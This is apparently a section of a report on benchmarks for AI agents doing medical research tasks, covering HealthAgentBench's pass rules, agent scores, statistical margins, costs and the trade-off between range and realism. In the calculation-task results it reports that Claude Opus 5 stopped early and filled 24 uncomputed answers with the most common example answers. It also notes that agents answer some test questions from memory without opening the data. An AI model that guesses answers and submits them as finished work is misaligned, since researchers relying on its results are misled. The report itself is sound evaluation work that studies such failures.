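The answer key never enters the agent's container. A separate program downloads the data with the user's credentials, gives the agent only the files it is allowed to see, and shuts down before the agent starts. Another container scores the submission. File names don't reveal which dataset the patients come from, and the agent has no internet access except to the model. It therefore can't look up the answers during a run, although a model may have seen some of the public datasets in training.

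Every task is either passed or failed. The table gives the rule for each category and the most tasks that any agent passed.

| Category | Tasks | Rule for passing | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a chest X-ray report | 10 | At least three of five votes by an LLM judge find no significant error | 6 |
| Finding abnormalities in a chest CT scan | 10 | Every label right | 3 |
| Finding knee injuries in MRI scans | 10 | All six answers right | 2 |
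| Marking the tumour on a pathology slide | 10 | F1 of at least 0.90 for the selected squares | 9 |
| Picking out the slides with tumour | 10 | Exactly the right set from eight slides | 6 |
| Finding errors in records | 8 | Every planted error found, and at least 10% of flagged rows genuine | 4 |
| Calculating answers from records | 6 | Every answer right, within a tolerance | 6 |
| Predicting a first diagnosis | 6 | At least as good as a standard model | 6 |
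| Predicting cancer survival | 5 | Better than two standard models on three measures | 5 |

Scan tasks are graded strictly. In one CT task, Claude Opus 5.5 got five of six labels right but failed because it missed a hiatal hernia. The labels come from radiologists' reports, and no independent radiologist has checked the cases where a model disagrees with them, so some failures may be due to errors in the answer key.

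#### Overall results

In the October 2026 version, each of six agents attempted every task once. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. The costs for GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 are sums of the published averages per task.

| Agent | Tasks passed (of 75) | 95% interval | Imaging tasks passed (of 50) | Other tasks passed (of 25) | Cost of all 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
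| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 (57.3%) | 46–68% | 23 | 20 | $354 |
| GPT-6-astra | 38 (50.7%) | 40–62% | 22 | 16 | $284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 (50.7%) | 40–62% | 23 | 15 | $136 |
| GPT-6-sol | 31 (41.3%) | 31–53% | 18 | 13 | $120 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 26 (34.7%) | 25–46% | 17 | 9 | $189 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 (32.0%) | 23–43% | 11 | 13 | $505 |

Two thirds of the tasks involve medical images, so the overall score reflects image reading more than work with records. Opus 5.5 passed 46% of the imaging tasks and 80% of the other 25. Those 25 tasks are the most relevant to a group that does research with hospital databases.

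The June 2026 version had 54 tasks in seven categories, and its best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed about 42%. That score can't be compared directly with the 57.3% in October, because the team had removed two categories (matching patients to clinical trials and converting records between formats) and added four, and the October results don't include GPT-5.5. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is better evidence of progress, because both attempted the same 75 tasks.

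#### Data audits and combined questions

In the data-audit tasks, the agent has to find errors that the team planted in the small public sample of MIMIC-IV. The errors include misplaced decimal points, duplicate records that contradict each other, and patients whose recorded sex or age conflicts with their other records. The agent has to search eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in all. Four tasks specify the kinds of error to look for, and four harder ones use the same data but give only a general instruction to check it.

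The largest audit has 69 planted errors, and an agent that misses any of them fails. An agent with an independent 99% chance of finding each error would pass about half the time, but in practice errors come in groups. On the version that names the kinds of error, Sonnet 5.5 found 58 of the 69. Ten of the 11 it missed were decimal errors in prescriptions, so one more kind of check might have caught nearly all of them. Opus 5.5 found all 69, and about 79% of the rows it flagged were errors.

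The calculation tasks allow a direct test of the effect of workload. Five of them divide 51 questions by type, and the sixth contains all 51. The agent has the same database, the same 1,020 worked examples and one hour for each task.

| Agent | Right answers in the five separate tasks | Right answers in the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 51 |
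| GPT-6-astra | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-6-sol | 40 | 43 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 27 |

Opus 5 stopped after 14 minutes with 27 answers calculated. It filled in the other 24 with the most common answers from the examples, and two of those were right. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 divided the calculations among several copies of themselves and got everything right. Each model had only one attempt, so small differences in the table mean little, but the drop for Opus 5 is too large to ignore. Short tasks would not have revealed this kind of failure, because Opus 5 could do nearly all the calculations in smaller batches.

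### What a small benchmark can distinguish

If we treat the 75 tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar tasks, 43 passes give a 95% interval of 46% to 68% for the success rate. This interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than adding and subtracting the same margin from the observed rate. The table gives the approximate margin for benchmarks of different sizes when the success rate is near 50%.

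| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| RWE-bench, hard subset | 32 | ±17 |
| HealthAgentBench | 75 | ±11 |
| PhysicianBench | 100 | ±10 |
| RWE-bench | 162 | ±8 |
| MedAgentBench | 300 | ±6 |
| MedQA test questions | 1,273 | ±3 |

Two agents can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably, because they attempted the same tasks. For paired results like these, McKinney and colleagues describe McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. The published category totals imply that Opus 5.5 passed at least eight tasks that GPT-6-astra failed, and that GPT-6-astra passed at least three that Opus 5.5 failed. A split of eight to three gives a p-value of 0.23, and the p-value would be higher if there were more tasks that only one of them passed. Opus 5.5's lead of five tasks could therefore easily be chance. Its lead of 17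 tasks over GPT-5.6-sol is significant at the usual 0.05 level, regardless of how many tasks both agents passed.

Even this is somewhat generous, because some tasks repeat others. All six calculation tasks draw on the same 51 questions, and they account for four tasks of Opus 5.5's five-task lead over GPT-6-astra. Without them, Opus 5.5 passes 37 of the remaining 69 tasks and GPT-6-astra passes 36.

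Researchers would need about 870 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 57% and 51% if the agents took separate tests. If both agents took the same tasks, about 260 could be enough, provided their results differed on as few tasks as the category totals allow. Repeating the existing 75 tasks would average out chance variation in an agent's results on each task, but would not show how it performs on other tasks.

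### What realism costs

An agent uses many more tokens on a long task than a model does on an exam question. With the RWEAgent scaffold, the open model GLM-4.7 used nearly a million tokens per RWE-bench task. MiniMax-M2.1 used more than 1.4 million in OpenHands, with no better results than in RWEAgent. At a million tokens per task, running all 162 tasks three times would use almost 500 million. If a model used 2,000 tokens per MedQA question, the entire test would use about 2.5 million, as many as two or three RWE-bench tasks.

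Li and colleagues created the hard subset of RWE-bench partly to reduce this expense. It has a fifth of the tasks, but its scores have about twice the margin of error.

HealthAgentBench's most cost-effective agents are GPT-6-sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, meaning that no other agent passed as many tasks for less money. Running one of them on the whole suite costs $120 to $354, not counting the LLM judge, the computers or discarded attempts. Most research groups can afford this. Even 260 tasks at Opus 5.5's average price would cost about $1,200.

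Making 260 good tasks would take much more work. If each round of review took the full 20 minutes, physicians spent more than 65 hours checking PhysicianBench's 100 tasks, in addition to writing them. For HealthAgentBench, three radiologists checked the ten X-ray reports.

Access to data limits who can run the tests. HealthAgentBench distributes no patient data, and its script downloads the files once the user has permission. Tasks in four categories, 36 of the 75 in total, require approval from a data provider. Data agreements can also limit which models researchers may test. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's Azure service because of the agreement covering their patient data.

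### Choosing between range and realism

A hospital or research group usually has several jobs for an agent, and success at one poorly predicts success at the others. For example, Opus 5.5 passed all six calculation tasks but only two of the ten CT tasks. An agent can also score higher on a narrow test by learning its conventions, as when notes on earlier mistakes raised an agent's score on MedAgentBench. Large collections of tasks can also supply enough examples for training.

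Xu and colleagues used runs from MedAgentGym to train a model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. They tested it with an agent that solved 17% of tasks on its first attempt. When the agent made 16 attempts at each task, at least one was correct for 45% of tasks, and the judge picked a correct one for about 42%. Training such a judge requires many more tasks with known answers than a set of 100 carefully reviewed cases can provide.

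These advantages are of limited use to someone who wants an agent to carry out a study. Thousands of single queries would not reveal whether the agent attaches one X-ray to two hospital admissions, because it makes that mistake when combining data. A shorter test can also rank the wrong model higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on MedAgentBench but did far worse than GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench.

When deciding whether to use an agent for research, a small number of long, realistic tasks is more useful than a precise score on short ones. A broad suite is more useful earlier, for ruling out weak models before paying for long runs. It is also better for a hospital that has not yet decided which jobs to give an agent.

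### Which limits better methods could ease

Some of the conflict between range and realism comes from software, and developers have already reduced that part. HealthAgentBench runs scans, pathology slides and record databases through the same kind of container, and MedAgentGym does the same for 12 datasets that once had their own formats. Computing costs can also fall as agents improve. Opus 5.5 passed 19 more HealthAgentBench tasks than Opus 5 and cost about 30% less.

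A program can generate more tasks when it can also determine the right answers. HealthAgentBench used fixed rules to plant errors in its records, so producing another audit with different errors would take little work. The same applies to calculations and to selecting patients by explicit criteria, where a program can compute the correct answers for any database. But 500 audits built from the same rules would mostly test the same few checks, and the calculated margin of error would be too small.

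Generated tasks also need checking. *DSGym* (2026), a framework for testing and training data-science agents, reports that agents can answer some questions in existing tests from memory or common patterns, without opening the files. Running agents without the data, as in ClinLens, would identify many such questions with little effort.

Training on generated tasks has worked better elsewhere than MedAgentGym's lack of transfer might suggest. Du et al. (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, trained models to use tools in automatically built environments, and one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, gained 8.7 points on a different kind of test. *DSGym* reports that training on 2,000 generated examples, verified by running code, substantially improved a small model on standard analysis tests. Neither result concerns hospital research, so they show only that transfer from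 generated tasks is possible.

Answer keys for whole studies are harder to automate, so here more realism does require more expert time for every task. A language model drafted the questions for RWE-bench, but people had to correct them and remove clues. A program can't determine whether a study should have adjusted for another confounder, and experts may disagree about it.

Giving agents someone to consult is more feasible. A language model with the original study's code could play the senior researcher and answer questions such as whether a past cancer excludes a patient. EHR-ChatQA needed an additional model to catch its simulated user's mistakes, and a simulated researcher would need similar checks, including one that it doesn't reveal the results.

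Adding hospitals is the hardest way to widen a benchmark's range. Few databases other than MIMIC would suit RWE-bench, so all 162 of its studies use patients from one Boston hospital. An agent could do well on them by knowing where that hospital records infusions or how its staff code diagnoses, and then struggle with a database organised differently. HealthAgentBench uses data from several institutions, but usually only one dataset per category, so it doesn't test whether an agent can do the same task at a second hospital.

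McKinney and colleagues recommend testing at other sites, especially when developers built a system at just one. A hospital could test an agent on studies without releasing any records, by running the agent on its own computers and comparing the results with its unpublished analyses. Li and colleagues avoided customising their setup to particular tasks so that others could adapt it to different databases, but each new hospital would still need staff to prepare the protocols and check the answers.
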